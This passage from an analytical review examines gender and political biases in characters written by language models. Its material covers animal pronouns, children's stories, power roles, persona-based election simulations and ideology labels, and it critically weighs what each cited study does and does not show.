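Finkley and colleagues collected 23,800 animal stories, of which 40.6 percent had a masculine animal and only 2.2 percent a feminine one. The rest either used a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it", or avoided pronouns by repeating a noun such as "the bear". These shares varied a great deal between models. The last column below is calculated from the published shares and excludes animals without a gender.

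| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
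| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Mistral made the animal female in only nine stories (0.2 percent), all about cats. Across all the models, cats made up more than half of the female animals. Bears were female in 8 stories out of 3,400 and dogs in 19. Only Claude wrote at least one female of every species.

The setting made little difference. Finkley and colleagues included a kitchen because of its domestic associations, but kitchen stories had slightly fewer female characters (1.8 percent) than river stories (2.8 percent). Changing the temperature made no large difference either.

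The human figures come from volunteers for *The Pudding*. Their instructions described the task as a repeat of a 1980s study of "our predictive tendencies" so that they wouldn't think about gender. *The Pudding* recruited them through social media and email with a chance to win merchandise, so their 13.4 percent is not a reliable estimate of the rate for English speakers.

According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the senior researcher on the animal study, had earlier examined the animals in 300 popular children's books. Most of the 13 most common species were usually male, though cats, ducks and birds leaned slightly female. Frogs and wolves were "he" more than 90 percent of the time. Human authors therefore also have a strong male default for some animals, but the models produce almost no females even among the species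 that human authors often make female.

### Does "it" erase female characters?

Finkley and colleagues summarize the lesson of these results as "neutrality bites". They suspect that developers have trained models to avoid gender when a prompt leaves it open, to guard against bias. The characters who do have a gender are almost all male, though the result looks fair because most of the animals have none. A child who hears many of these stories will hear many characters called "it" or "he" and almost none called "she". Finkley and colleagues argue that visibility in fiction matters, both to the people it represents and to everyone else, and that developers should aim for a more even spread of genders, with ambiguity as one option among several.

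The argument makes two claims, one about where the neutrality comes from and one about what it does. The second is easier to check.

A model that made 95 percent of its animals gender-neutral and split the rest evenly between males and females would write 2.5 percent females, hardly more than the six models did, without favouring males. A low female share can therefore come from neutrality, from a male default among the gendered animals, or from both.

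People also completed the river stories, so we can roughly compare how much neutrality and the male default each reduce the number of female animals in the models' stories. People gave a gender to 53 percent of their animals, and a quarter of those were female. The models gave a gender to 34 percent, and 8 percent of those were female, which is 2.8 percent of all their animals. If the models had assigned gender as often as people did but kept their own mix of "he" and "she", that share would have risen to about 4.3 percent. If they had stayed as neutral as they were but used people's mix, it would have risen to about 8.7 percent. This suggests that the male default accounts for more of the shortage of female animals than neutrality does.

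Comparing the models also gives no support to the idea that less neutrality would by itself produce more female characters, though six models are too few to establish a trend. OLMo 3 is the most neutral by a wide margin but has the second-highest share of female characters, and when it uses a gendered pronoun, its mix is close to that of people. GPT-5.1 is the least neutral, yet only 1.8 percent of its characters are female. Mistral fits the idea better, because it is neutral and its gendered characters are almost all male.

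Cats support Finkley and colleagues' argument better. In the river stories, the models avoided gendering 88.6 percent of cats, while people avoided gendering 52.7 percent. For dogs, the models avoided gender in 35.9 percent of stories and people in 43.3 percent. When the models did gender a cat, they made it female roughly two times in five, far more often than any other common animal in the study. So the models most often avoided gender for one of the few animals they sometimes made female. Neutrality does remove female cats, but it can't explain the shortage of female dogs and bears, because the models used "he" freely for those animals.

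There is much less evidence for the other claim, that developers trained this neutrality into the models. English speakers ordinarily call an animal "it" when they don't know its sex, and nearly half of the human-written stories also avoided gender. "It" is less expected for a pig that talks and has errands, since characters in fables are usually "he". In one OLMo story, the pig reaches the river, where "it gazed at the rippling waters and sighed contentedly". The pronoun reads a little oddly for a character with feelings, but that is weak evidence that developers chose it as a policy.

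Other details also count against a learned rule for inclusive language. A model that had learned one would presumably write "they" fairly often, but Finkley and colleagues found "they" for a single animal in only two of 23,800 stories. GPT-5.1 made birds neutral 99.3 percent of the time, while dogs, bears, pigs, rabbits and mice were each more than 77 percent masculine. A rule against assuming gender would presumably apply to rabbits as well as birds. The pattern looks more like the habits of English prose, in which writers often call a bird "it" and usually treat a dog as a companion.

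Finkley and colleagues also chose talking animals partly because they expected that developers had not trained models for this case, as they almost certainly had for stories about people at work. If that is right, the neutrality came from something other than such training. In support, they cite Tarleton Gillespie, who found in 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI models often avoided gendering the subject of an ambiguous story, and who thought deliberate intervention was almost certain. Walsh told UW News that researchers can only probe such models from the outside. OLMo 3, the most neutral of the six, is an exception because its training data are public, so researchers could search them for examples that teach a model to write "it".

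The study measured what models write, so it doesn't show whether children picture a bear called "it" as a boy. If they do, neutral stories add to the male majority, which strengthens the argument. But girls lose nothing from a neutral bear if children picture it however they like.

### Stories for three-year-olds

In a third study, GPT-4o generates more male than female characters even when the characters are human, which complicates the contrast so far between people and animals.

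Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 very short stories in words a three-year-old would understand. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models with 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters. They counted gendered words, including names, throughout each story rather than classifying a main character. They calculated the gender gap as the male share of those words minus the female share, so a story with only male words scores 1 and a balanced one scores 0.

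When the prompt included no details about the characters, GPT-4o had a gap of 0.43, meaning about 72 percent of the gendered words were male. Three other models scored between 0.39 and 0.47. The exception was the smallest DeepSeek model, at −0.06, but human raters gave its stories the lowest marks for quality, so its balance may not mean much.

Other prompts added a character trait, such as "caring" or "reckless". With one trait added, GPT-4o's gap fell to 0.28, or 64 percent male words, and Masoudian and colleagues conclude that adding traits reduces the bias. Their prompts don't quite support that conclusion, because the ones with a trait also included an instruction that the story should be about humans, and the ones without a trait did not. Without that instruction, the model may have written some stories about puppies, and Finkley and colleagues found that dogs are usually male. Some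 or all of the drop could therefore come from replacing puppies with children. The stories are public, so anyone could check this by sorting the 28,668 without a trait into animal and human ones.

But even in the versions about humans, 64 percent of GPT-4o's gendered words were male, although most of its worker characters were women. A story about a girl, her father and her two brothers has a female main character but many male words. This difference between the measures might explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it, because a main character usually gets most of the pronouns.

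GPT-4o's stories about recklessness were more male than its average story without a trait 95 percent of the time. For assertiveness, the figure was only 31 percent, even though psychologists list it as a male stereotype. Across the models, flattering traits shifted stories towards female words even when the traits were stereotypically male, while unflattering male traits shifted them further towards men. Masoudian and colleagues connect this with the "women are wonderful" effect, a known human tendency to think of women in more positive terms. The effect may also influence the occupation stories, because the main character in a story about a lawyer is usually a good lawyer.

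### Who has the power in the plot

So far the counts have concerned main characters or whole stories. Neither shows whether the woman in a story gives help or needs it.

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) used prompts that didn't state any character's gender or race. Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 short texts from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Half of the prompts set up no difference in power between characters. One, for example, asked for a story about an American student who excels in a class. The other half added a character who depends on the first, so the star student now mentors a struggling one. Other pairs were a doctor and a patient, or a person who pays the bill and the partner who doesn't.

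In the neutral stories, women appeared about 1.07 times as often as in the census. Non-binary characters made up less than 0.5 percent of the characters from every model except ChatGPT 3.5.

For the unequal stories, Shieh and colleagues calculated a subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the dependent characters divided by its share of the dominant ones. If women are 60 percent of the mentees and 40 percent of the mentors, their ratio is 1.5. In school stories, women were generally dominant. For women with names typical of white Americans, the median ratio was 0.25, so their share of the star students was four times their share of the struggling ones. But in work stories, women were more often the new employee or the patient than the manager or the doctor. The man was dominant in 66.4 percent of 14,282 stories about a straight couple with unequal finances.

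These averages hide a strong interaction with race, which Shieh and colleagues inferred from first names.

| Name in school stories | Star student | Struggling student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |

Characters named Sarah are star students nearly twice as often as struggling ones, while those named Maria are struggling students 37 times as often as stars. A study that counted only women would combine the two names and miss this difference, and one that counted only main characters would leave out most of the Marias. The five models are three years old, so current ones may not have the same ratios. But counting only main characters has the same weakness with any model, because even if we know that 80 percent of a model's surgeons are women, we don't know who their patients are.

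*He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) also found unequal roles in newer products. In stories from 112 prompts spread over ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, men had plans and ambitions, while women had emotions and caring duties. The sample is small for four products, so the result is closer to anecdotal evidence than to a reliable measurement.

### Which explanations fit the data

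Why does the same model write female lawyers and male bears? The studies rule out some answers and leave others open.

Differences between models can't fully explain the contrast between animals and workers, because GPT-4o appears in both sets of results. The large number of neutral animals can't fully explain it either. Without them, GPT-4o's animals are still only 7 percent female, while a clear majority of its workers are women.

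A simple split between humans and animals is a more promising explanation. Finkley and colleagues cite earlier research which found that female humans became steadily more common in children's books over the twentieth century, while female animals did not. A model trained on such books could learn different gender patterns for humans and animals, which would explain why its animal characters are more often male than its human ones. It doesn't explain why women are such a large majority of the workers, or why GPT-4o's stories for three-year-olds lean male even when they are about humans.

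Targeted post-training would explain more, since it fits all three results. Researchers and journalists have complained for years about models that assume doctors are men, so developers had a reason to correct that assumption but no comparable reason to correct the default for bears or toddlers. Women would then be overrepresented in the roles that drew complaints, while the older male default would remain elsewhere. But the results would also fit if nobody had targeted gender and post-training had made models more likely to write a competent, likeable heroine whenever a story needs a professional. The findings on flattering traits and star students slightly favor this second explanation. To tell whether post-training is responsible at all, researchers have to compare a model before and after it, as Gadhia and colleagues did for occupations.

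The form of the prompt is the remaining possible explanation, and the existing data can't rule it out. Chen and colleagues required a full name, while Finkley and colleagues asked for three sentences about a nameless animal. Perhaps models tend to invent women's names largely regardless of occupation. No study has used the same prompt for human and animal characters, and Finkley and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with human characters among their limitations.

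An inexpensive experiment could test whether occupation, species or names explain the characters' gender. A researcher could ask one model for stories about a nurse, a bear, and a bear who works as a nurse, each with and without a full name, and do the same for a mechanic. If occupation prompts lead the model to write women, the working bears should be mostly female. If species determines gender, they should still be male. If names are responsible, nurses with full names should be female more often than nurses without them, and the same should hold for bears.

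### When the prompt states a gender

A user can ask for a female bear, but the model still gives her different traits from those it gives a male bear.

Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Tales*, studied children's stories whose prompts described the main character as a girl or a boy. Attributes related to appearance were 55.26 percent more frequent for girls. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026), which extends this line of work to eight languages, cites a 2021 finding by Lucy and Bamman that GPT-3's stories tied female characters to domestic settings and passive roles. It also notes that most of the research so far has covered English and a few other widely used languages.

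Muthukumarana and colleagues instead stated the listener's gender in their prompts for bedtime stories, along with one of 35 countries as the family's origin. They compared the stories for sons and daughters by counting words from published dictionaries. "Agency" covers words about initiative and achievement, and "communion" covers words about warmth and relationships.

| Type of word | Stories for sons compared with stories for daughters |
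| --- | --- |
| Agency | +8.5% |
| Communion | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | +18.9% |
| Ability | +13.0% |
| Sociability | −14.4% |

Words about careers more than doubled for sons, but the whole collection contained only 320 of them, too few to make that figure reliable. The overall shift towards agency and away from communion was consistent. Pooled across the models, it appeared for all 35 countries and all 12 kinds of storyteller. All 15 models with enough usable stories used more agency words relative to communion words for sons, though the difference for Mistral 7B was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newest models in the set.

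The difference in a single story is small. Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per thousand and communion words fell from 49.3 to 46.0, a change of about half a word of each kind in a 150-word story. A parent would be unlikely to notice this in one story, and whether a child would absorb it over several hundred is unknown.

Word counts are also an imperfect guide to what a story is like. Three people compared 50 pairs of stories, and their judgements of warmth agreed fairly well with the communion counts (a correlation of 0.67). The correlation for agency was 0.25, which is too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size, so the finding about warmth is better supported than the finding about initiative.

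The hero's gender isn't necessarily the listener's. A model asked to write a story for a son may write about a boy, and if it usually does, these figures combine its choice of the hero's gender with how it writes a hero of that gender. Muthukumarana and colleagues counted words across all the characters, so their results don't separate the two. Separating them would require recording the hero's gender in each story and comparing, for example, the girls in stories for daughters with the girls in stories for sons.

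## The political views models give invented people

Few studies have measured whether models give characters political views when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Nearly all the evidence comes from prompts that require a view, so it shows which views models choose when they must choose one.

### Unprompted politics in fiction

Studies published in 2025 and 2026 have recorded many features of characters in AI-written fiction, but generally not their politics. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* recorded places, names and professions in about 20,000 stories. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared model-written and human-written protagonists on eight aspects of portrayal, such as whether the character changes during the story. The research on AI stories that Finkley and colleagues review is mostly about gender, though one study also covers class and ethnicity.

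These studies suggest how often characters might have reason to mention politics. About half of the *Elias* stories mention a lighthouse, and nearly half have a "keeper", a character with little reason to name a party. Mayors appear in a few percent of the stories, but the study didn't record their political views. *StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories moralize more than human ones, by roughly 20 percent on a five-point scale, but mostly avoid naming real brands, places and works. If models also avoid naming parties, their characters would have firm views about greed and kindness but no party. This is a guess, but anyone with a collection of stories could check it.

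The closest thing to a political reading of ordinary AI fiction suggests that it does not lean progressive. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, sent GPT-4o mini the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story", filling in 236 nationalities and collecting 50 stories for each. The 11,800 stories overwhelmingly shared one plot, in which the protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing community events.

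The plots Rettberg and Wigers analysed sound conservative, at least with a small c, but they don't establish the characters' politics, since a woman who revives the harvest festival could support any party. The study also covers only one small model. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that a model with left-leaning survey answers will write left-wing heroes.

There is even less evidence about villains. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) includes a sample plot in which a mega-corporation starts mining a planet and a nomadic tribe defends its home. A researcher classifying the characters' politics could label the heroes environmentalists and the villain a capitalist. But this is only one plot, and human science fiction had greedy mining companies long before language models existed. No one seems to have counted how often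 models cast companies as villains compared with, say, tyrannical governments.

Researchers can classify the politics of a fictional character. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), people wrote a story about Rebecca or Thomas at a town hall meeting on affordable housing, and the researchers classified the character as liberal or conservative. But the researchers had set up the model to suggest one stance or the other to the writers, so the political slant came from the researchers. Running the same scenario with an ordinary model would come closer to measuring the politics a model gives characters without such instructions, although a story about a housing meeting almost requires the character to take a position.

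Some researchers keep politics out of the text a model writes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) states a party and an ideology in its personas, and separately asks for life stories of about 120 words "without political issues". This is sensible for a survey simulation, but it removes what a study of the political content that models add unprompted would count.

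### When the prompt asks for an affiliation

In 2024, models asked to give a character a political affiliation usually chose "liberal". *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Cohere's Command R+ for a 200-word description of a person, including occupation, religion and political affiliation. Each model then had to fill in a list and classify the person's politics as liberal, neutral or conservative.

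GPT-4o mini described 1,000 invented people, given only a typical man's or woman's name for each, and labelled 999 of them liberal. Claude and Llama also labelled more than 90 percent of such people liberal. All four models tested rarely chose "neutral", although many real Americans would.

Stating a person's generation could reverse the liberal pattern. When the prompt asked for a Baby Boomer, Llama made the person conservative every time, Claude 90 percent of the time and Command R+ 78 percent, but GPT-4o mini did so only 18 percent of the time. Most of this effect disappeared when the prompt suggested the person's age only through a name. Llama seems to have picked the most likely label for each type of person and used it almost without exception. A fixed push to the left can't explain why it made nearly everyone liberal but every declared Baby Boomer conservative.

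Wang and colleagues point out that listing the options may lead a model to choose answers it would not otherwise give. "Liberal" also came first in the list, which may have made a model more likely to choose it, although the results for Baby Boomers show that position didn't determine the choice. The result is still useful because the model that wrote the character also stated the character's politics, so nobody had to infer them. *The Personality Trap* (2026) also has models report a political orientation for personas based on personality tests.

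### How a simulated electorate moved left

Li and colleagues tested the effect of having a model write more of a persona. They started with census data for 1,000 imaginary people per state and had six open models add detail. Together the models wrote about a million personas in four tiers.

| Tier | What it contains | Politics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state, with no model-written text | Absent |
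| Objective table | Adds education, occupation, income and similar facts, mostly from fixed categories | Absent |
| Subjective table | Adds personality scores, lifestyle, ideology and party | Elicited |
| Free description | A vivid portrait written from the census facts | Volunteered, if there is any |

Li and colleagues then gave a model one persona and one multiple-choice question, and the model chose an answer on the persona's behalf. They instructed it to be faithful to the persona and to avoid "overly politically correct views" that didn't fit. They also tried several other wordings meant to encourage neutrality, but the results didn't change substantially.

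In one run, Llama 3.1 70B generated the personas and simulated their votes in the 2024 presidential election. The census-only personas produced the most realistic map. The vote moved left as the amount of model-written content increased, and with free descriptions every state voted Democratic, whereas Donald Trump won 31 states in the real election. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted left, even though the models' training data presumably included those results.

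A clean sweep can come from a small lean, because a state counts as Democratic at 51 percent and making the model choose a single answer can magnify the lean. Suppose a state has 1,000 identical personas, each with a 55 percent chance of voting Republican. A model that always picks the likelier party will produce 1,000 Republican votes. If a few added sentences lower the chance to 45 percent, it will produce none. Li and colleagues told the model to choose at random, according to the probabilities, when several answers were possible, but a model may not follow that instruction well.

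Li and colleagues also asked 20 questions about climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology. As the personas became more detailed, they increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper one that was worse for the environment, the humanities to science and engineering degrees, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers describe this as a shift from traditional to progressive views. The choice of car fits that description fairly well, though it may show only that the models wrote well-off people. A taste for musicals is not a political position. There were no real answers to compare these choices with, so the results show how the choices changed but not whether they were wrong.

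Li and colleagues ran a sentiment program on the personas to find out what had changed. The more a model wrote, the more positive and subjective its language became. In a word cloud of the Florida descriptions, the prominent words included "love", "proud", "family", "community", "cultural" and "heritage", while words about hardship were missing. The researchers suggest that cheerful, emotional portraits lead to skewed answers, particularly on social issues.

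This explanation is plausible but untested. "Family", "proud" and "heritage" would suit a conservative campaign leaflet just as well, and they closely resemble the themes of the small-town stories that Rettberg and Wigers collected. Some of the words may also come from the prompt, which required the model to elaborate on every census fact, including race. A direct test would be to rewrite the descriptions in a flat tone, keep the facts, and run the vote again.

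### Is the lean in the persona or in the reader?

A simulated vote has two steps. A model writes a persona, then the same model or another one reads the persona and assigns it a vote. A Democratic landslide could happen because the first step produces mostly Democrats, because the second step assigns Democratic votes to ordinary people, or both.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the personas. Their best evidence is the comparison between tiers, in which the reader and the question stayed the same while the text changed. The added text must therefore have caused the shift, so the reader can't be voting Democratic regardless of what it reads. The comparison doesn't show that the text contains left-wing opinions, because the reader could be responding to its warmth, its length or a family detail such as a Cuban grandmother.

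The subjective table may have a simple explanation, since a reader that sees "Liberal, Democrat" hardly needs to interpret anything, but the free descriptions are harder to explain.

Li and colleagues also gave each model's personas to all the other models. The mismatch with real elections appeared across the combinations, and they conclude that the bias is universal in persona-driven simulation. The drift therefore doesn't depend on a model reading its own writing. It's still unclear whether the personas themselves are left-wing, because all six models reading them might tend to treat pleasant, detailed people as Democrats.

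The score used for this check also doesn't show the direction of the error, which has to be read from the maps. The score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, which for a two-party vote is the gap between the simulated and real shares. If a state is 55 percent Republican, simulated shares of 40 and 70 percent both score 0.85.

Unlike the other models, Yi-34B, a Chinese chat model outside the main six, leaned strongly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election. Having Yi vote on behalf of the people Llama described would be informative. If Yi had them vote Republican, their descriptions could hardly be plainly Democratic.

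Another way to separate the two steps is to use personas that no language model wrote. In *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a statistical method to build more than 330,000 profiles from census and commercial data. When GPT-4o received only these demographic facts, the 2020 vote it simulated was on average 22.8 points too Democratic across 21 states. The average error was also 22.8 points when its direction was ignored, so the simulated vote was too Democratic in every state.

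Yu and colleagues then added the parties' platforms and the candidates' biographies, which reduced the error to 15 points. Finally, they had GPT-4o place each person on a scale from very liberal to very conservative before simulating their vote. The result was 0.3 points too Republican. The profiles had not changed, so most of the original lean must have come from how GPT-4o interpreted them. The same two-step method worked fairly well for 2024, leaving an error of 3 points towards the Democrats. But it made the simulated voters too predictable. The ideology GPT-4o assigned them explained their 2020 votes far better than real people's ideology explains real votes (a pseudo-R² of 0.91 against 0.44).

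The reader's lean isn't constant either. Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles of real people from a large academic election survey. For 2016, it predicted that 63 percent would vote Republican, when 48 percent had. (Their 2020 figures for the same test are hard to use, because the text describes them as Democratic support while the paper's formula defines them as the Republican share.)

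| Source of the profile | Reader | Election | Simulated vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census facts only | Llama 3.1 70B | 2024, all states | Closest to reality of the four tiers |
| Free description by Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 2024, all states | Democratic in every state |
| Statistical profile | Llama 3.1 70B | 2024, 11 states | 20 points too Democratic |
| Statistical profile | GPT-4o | 2020, 21 states | 23 points too Democratic |
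| Statistical profile, ideology inferred first | GPT-4o | 2020, 21 states | 0.3 points too Republican |
| Real survey respondents | GPT-4o | 2016 | 16 points too Republican |

The first and third rows seem to conflict, since the same Llama model did reasonably well with bare census facts in one study and badly with statistical profiles in the other. The profiles in the second study also included income, occupation and marital status, so they are closer to the objective table than to the meta tier. Yu and colleagues also offered "No Preference" as an answer and left it out of the totals. If Llama chose it more often for people who would otherwise have voted Republican, the remaining votes would look more Democratic.

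Simulations of real politicians also suggest that the political lean comes from the model reading the profile. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) gave models profiles of members of the parliament and asked the models to predict how each member would vote. The predictions leaned centre-left, although the members had real voting records and no model had invented their views.

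Both steps therefore seem to contribute. Wang and colleagues found models that labelled nearly everyone liberal when asked, and Yu and colleagues found readers that leaned left even without any model-written text. Nobody has yet shown that free descriptions, the only tier where models mention politics without being asked, contain many left-wing positions. Li and colleagues released their personas, so researchers could check this by coding a few thousand of them with names and pronouns masked.

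### PersonaHub and the political compass

PersonaHub is a collection of over a billion short character descriptions generated by language models, of which 200,000 are public. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Fröhling and colleagues, 2024) had four small models take the Political Compass Test as each of the 200,000 characters. The test places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Most characters landed in the left-libertarian quarter. Their positions differed from those the models took when answering without a persona.

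Many of these descriptions don't mention politics. *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025) gives examples from each quadrant of the political compass. Its libertarian-left examples include a graduate student who organizes protests, which is a reasonable placement, and a picky sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. Nothing in the fan's description is left-wing, so the fan's politics must have come from the model taking the test.

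The models in the 2024 study had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with seven models of up to 72 billion parameters. The characters still clustered in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, but those from larger models were more spread out. Characters from Llama 3.1 70B covered 49 percent of the compass area, compared with 35 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version. The results were broadly similar with 20,000 personas from a different collection.

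The detailed results were also unstable across the two studies. Both studies added the label "left-libertarian" to every description and measured how far the characters moved. In the 2024 study, the label moved Mistral's and Zephyr's characters about two points to the left on the economic axis. In the follow-up, it moved them to the right, by 0.7 and 1.1 points. The shifts for all four small models changed direction between the studies, although two of the original shifts were close to zero. The follow-up used cleaned-up descriptions and a standardized prompt, and these changes apparently reversed the result. The left-libertarian cluster appeared in both studies, so it is more reliable than any particular distance on the compass.

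### Votes and essays with hardly any character

Two other studies often come up as evidence of left-leaning models, but they have little to do with invented people.

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) first asked GPT-4 to answer a Pew questionnaire as an "average American", a very thin character. Across 19 questions, they measured how strongly its answers, and those of the real public, rose and fell with the answers of real left-wing Americans. The slope was 0.75 for GPT-4's average American and 0.45 for the real public, and they conclude that GPT-4's version is further left.

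The evidence is weaker than it looks from those two numbers. A steep slope can also mean that GPT-4 gave more extreme answers than a population average, which mixes people who disagree. By another measure in the same table, the share of variation explained, the real public tracked left-wing Americans slightly more closely than GPT-4 did (0.63 against 0.54).

In their second test, GPT-4 wrote one-paragraph opinion essays from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, and a language model compared them. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 of 19 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, and tied on two. The test included no characters, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4 would give the same views to people it invents.

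Newer models may differ from older ones in the political views they give invented people. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, and found that their news summaries drifted towards the centre. News summaries don't have invented characters, but the result is a reason not to assume that older findings of a left lean apply to current models.

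In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, Ricciuti (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash to vote in ten European elections, 100 times each. The first prompt did not describe a voter. The left-wing candidate got more votes than the right-wing one in 36 of the 40 combinations of model and country, though refusals were common. Claude refused to vote in 94 percent of the French runs, and in Italy it chose the right-wing Giorgia Meloni by 70 votes to 21.

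In the second experiment, the model had to vote as either a "very intelligent and knowledgeable" person or a "very stupid and ignorant" one. GPT-4o mostly refused. For the other three models, the right-wing candidate led in 3 of 30 combinations when the prompt described no voter, in 2 when the voter was intelligent, and in 24 when the voter was stupid. Gemini's French votes went from 100 for the left to 100 for the right.

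Ricciuti suggests that the models associate right-wing voters with lower intelligence, which would matter a good deal for fiction. But the right-wing candidates ranged from Friedrich Merz, a mainstream conservative, to Geert Wilders and Marine Le Pen, so the models may associate ignorance with populism more than with the right in general. A model asked to play a stupid person may also just reverse its usual answer. Ricciuti proposes instead asking models to describe a typical left-wing voter and a typical right-wing voter, which would produce actual characters whose intelligence readers could compare.

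## The link between a character's gender and its politics

Ordinary stories seldom reveal a character's politics. To test whether a model gives women and men different political views, researchers have therefore given it a female character and asked for her views, or shown it a political speech and asked whether the speaker was a man or a woman.

In a finished set of characters, the odds ratio between gender and politics is the same whether gender is used to predict politics or politics to predict gender. In experiments that give a model one attribute and ask for the other, the two directions can produce different results. A model might call most women liberal and still attribute a liberal speech to a man, because it attributes most speeches to men.

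### Early results from GPT-3 and Czech BERT

The earliest relevant finding is about how strongly characters are associated with politics, not which side they take. In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 single sentences from 402 works of contemporary fiction and had it continue each one five times. They ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. One of its 50 topics was politics, with words such as "government", "president" and "country".

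The politics topic made up 0.8 percentage points more of the text in stories with a male main character. With 50 topics, the average topic makes up 2 percent of the text. Some of the difference came from the opening sentences, so Lucy and Bamman also compared stories that began with the same sentence but in which GPT-3 generated different pronouns for the main character. The difference shrank to 0.3 points. When the opening sentence was political, GPT-3 was more likely to stay on the subject if the character was male.

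GPT-3 is out of date, but the result suggests a problem for studies that count the political views a model gives its characters without being asked. If female characters get fewer political scenes, fewer of them will have views that researchers can code, and those few may be unusual women, such as candidates and activists.

*How Gender Interacts with Political Values* (Al Ali and Libovický, 2024) found no link between a speaker's gender and its politics in Czech models. The study tested six models of the BERT type, which fill in missing words instead of writing stories. Czech verbs show the speaker's gender, so the Czech for "she said that she agrees" differs from "he said that he agrees" by a single word. The study followed each version with statements from a Czech survey and measured whether the model leaned towards "agrees" or "disagrees".

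On a five-point scale, men in the survey scored half a point higher than women on anti-authoritarianism. Five of the six models rated the male and female versions within 0.2 points of each other on all four political values tested, while the sixth was erratic. However, the models' ratings of different statements about the same value were scattered across the whole scale. Models with no consistent political values can hardly assign different ones to women and men, so this null result provides little evidence about larger models.

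### The same advertisement with different faces

*Demographic Biases in Political Ideology Attribution by Vision-Language Models* (2024) provides the clearest evidence of a link. In December 2024, Lee, Montgomery and Lai showed GPT-4o mini a campaign advertisement that asked for support and offered a free window sticker but mentioned no party or policy. They varied only the candidate's face, using computer-generated images of Black and white women and men.

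Lee and colleagues conveyed each candidate's gender through a picture, using 40 faces, ten for each combination of race and gender. They paired each face with four prompts and collected 50 responses to each pairing, 8,000 in total. Two prompts asked about the candidate's politics, and two told the model to answer as the candidate. All four required it to choose one of five labels, from "very conservative" to "very liberal".

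After the researchers removed refusals and unclear answers, 7,806 texts remained.

| Label | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very liberal | 25.6% | 14.1% |
| Liberal | 31.9% | 17.2% |
| Moderate | 42.3% | 65.9% |
| Conservative or very conservative | 0.2% | 2.7% |

The model put 57.6 percent of the women in one of the two liberal categories, compared with 31.3 percent of the men. The odds of a liberal label were 1.36 for women and 0.46 for men, which gives an odds ratio of about 3.

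Race had about as large an effect as gender. On a scale from −2 (very conservative) to 2 (very liberal), white men averaged 0.18. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.46 higher, Black men 0.49 higher and Black women 0.85 higher. If the effects of race and gender added up, Black women would score 0.95 higher, a difference from 0.85 that is small enough to be chance. Gender and race therefore each seem to make the label more liberal, more or less independently. In a set of stories where a larger share of the women than of the men are Black, the political gap between women and men would be wider than gender alone produces.

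All 113 conservative labels went to white candidates, and 106 of those were men.

Telling the model to speak as the candidate moved the average 0.65 points to the left, more than the 0.41-point gap between women and men. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a stronger expression of bias. The shift does show a stronger liberal lean, but their analysis estimates a single shift for all the faces, so it doesn't test whether the gap between women and men grew.

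The effective sample is also smaller than 7,806, because the same 20 women and 20 men appear about 200 times each. Lee and colleagues allowed for this in their statistics, and the difference between women and men remained well outside the range of chance. The face database keeps other features constant when it varies race, but the women's faces may differ from the men's in ways other than gender, such as expression.

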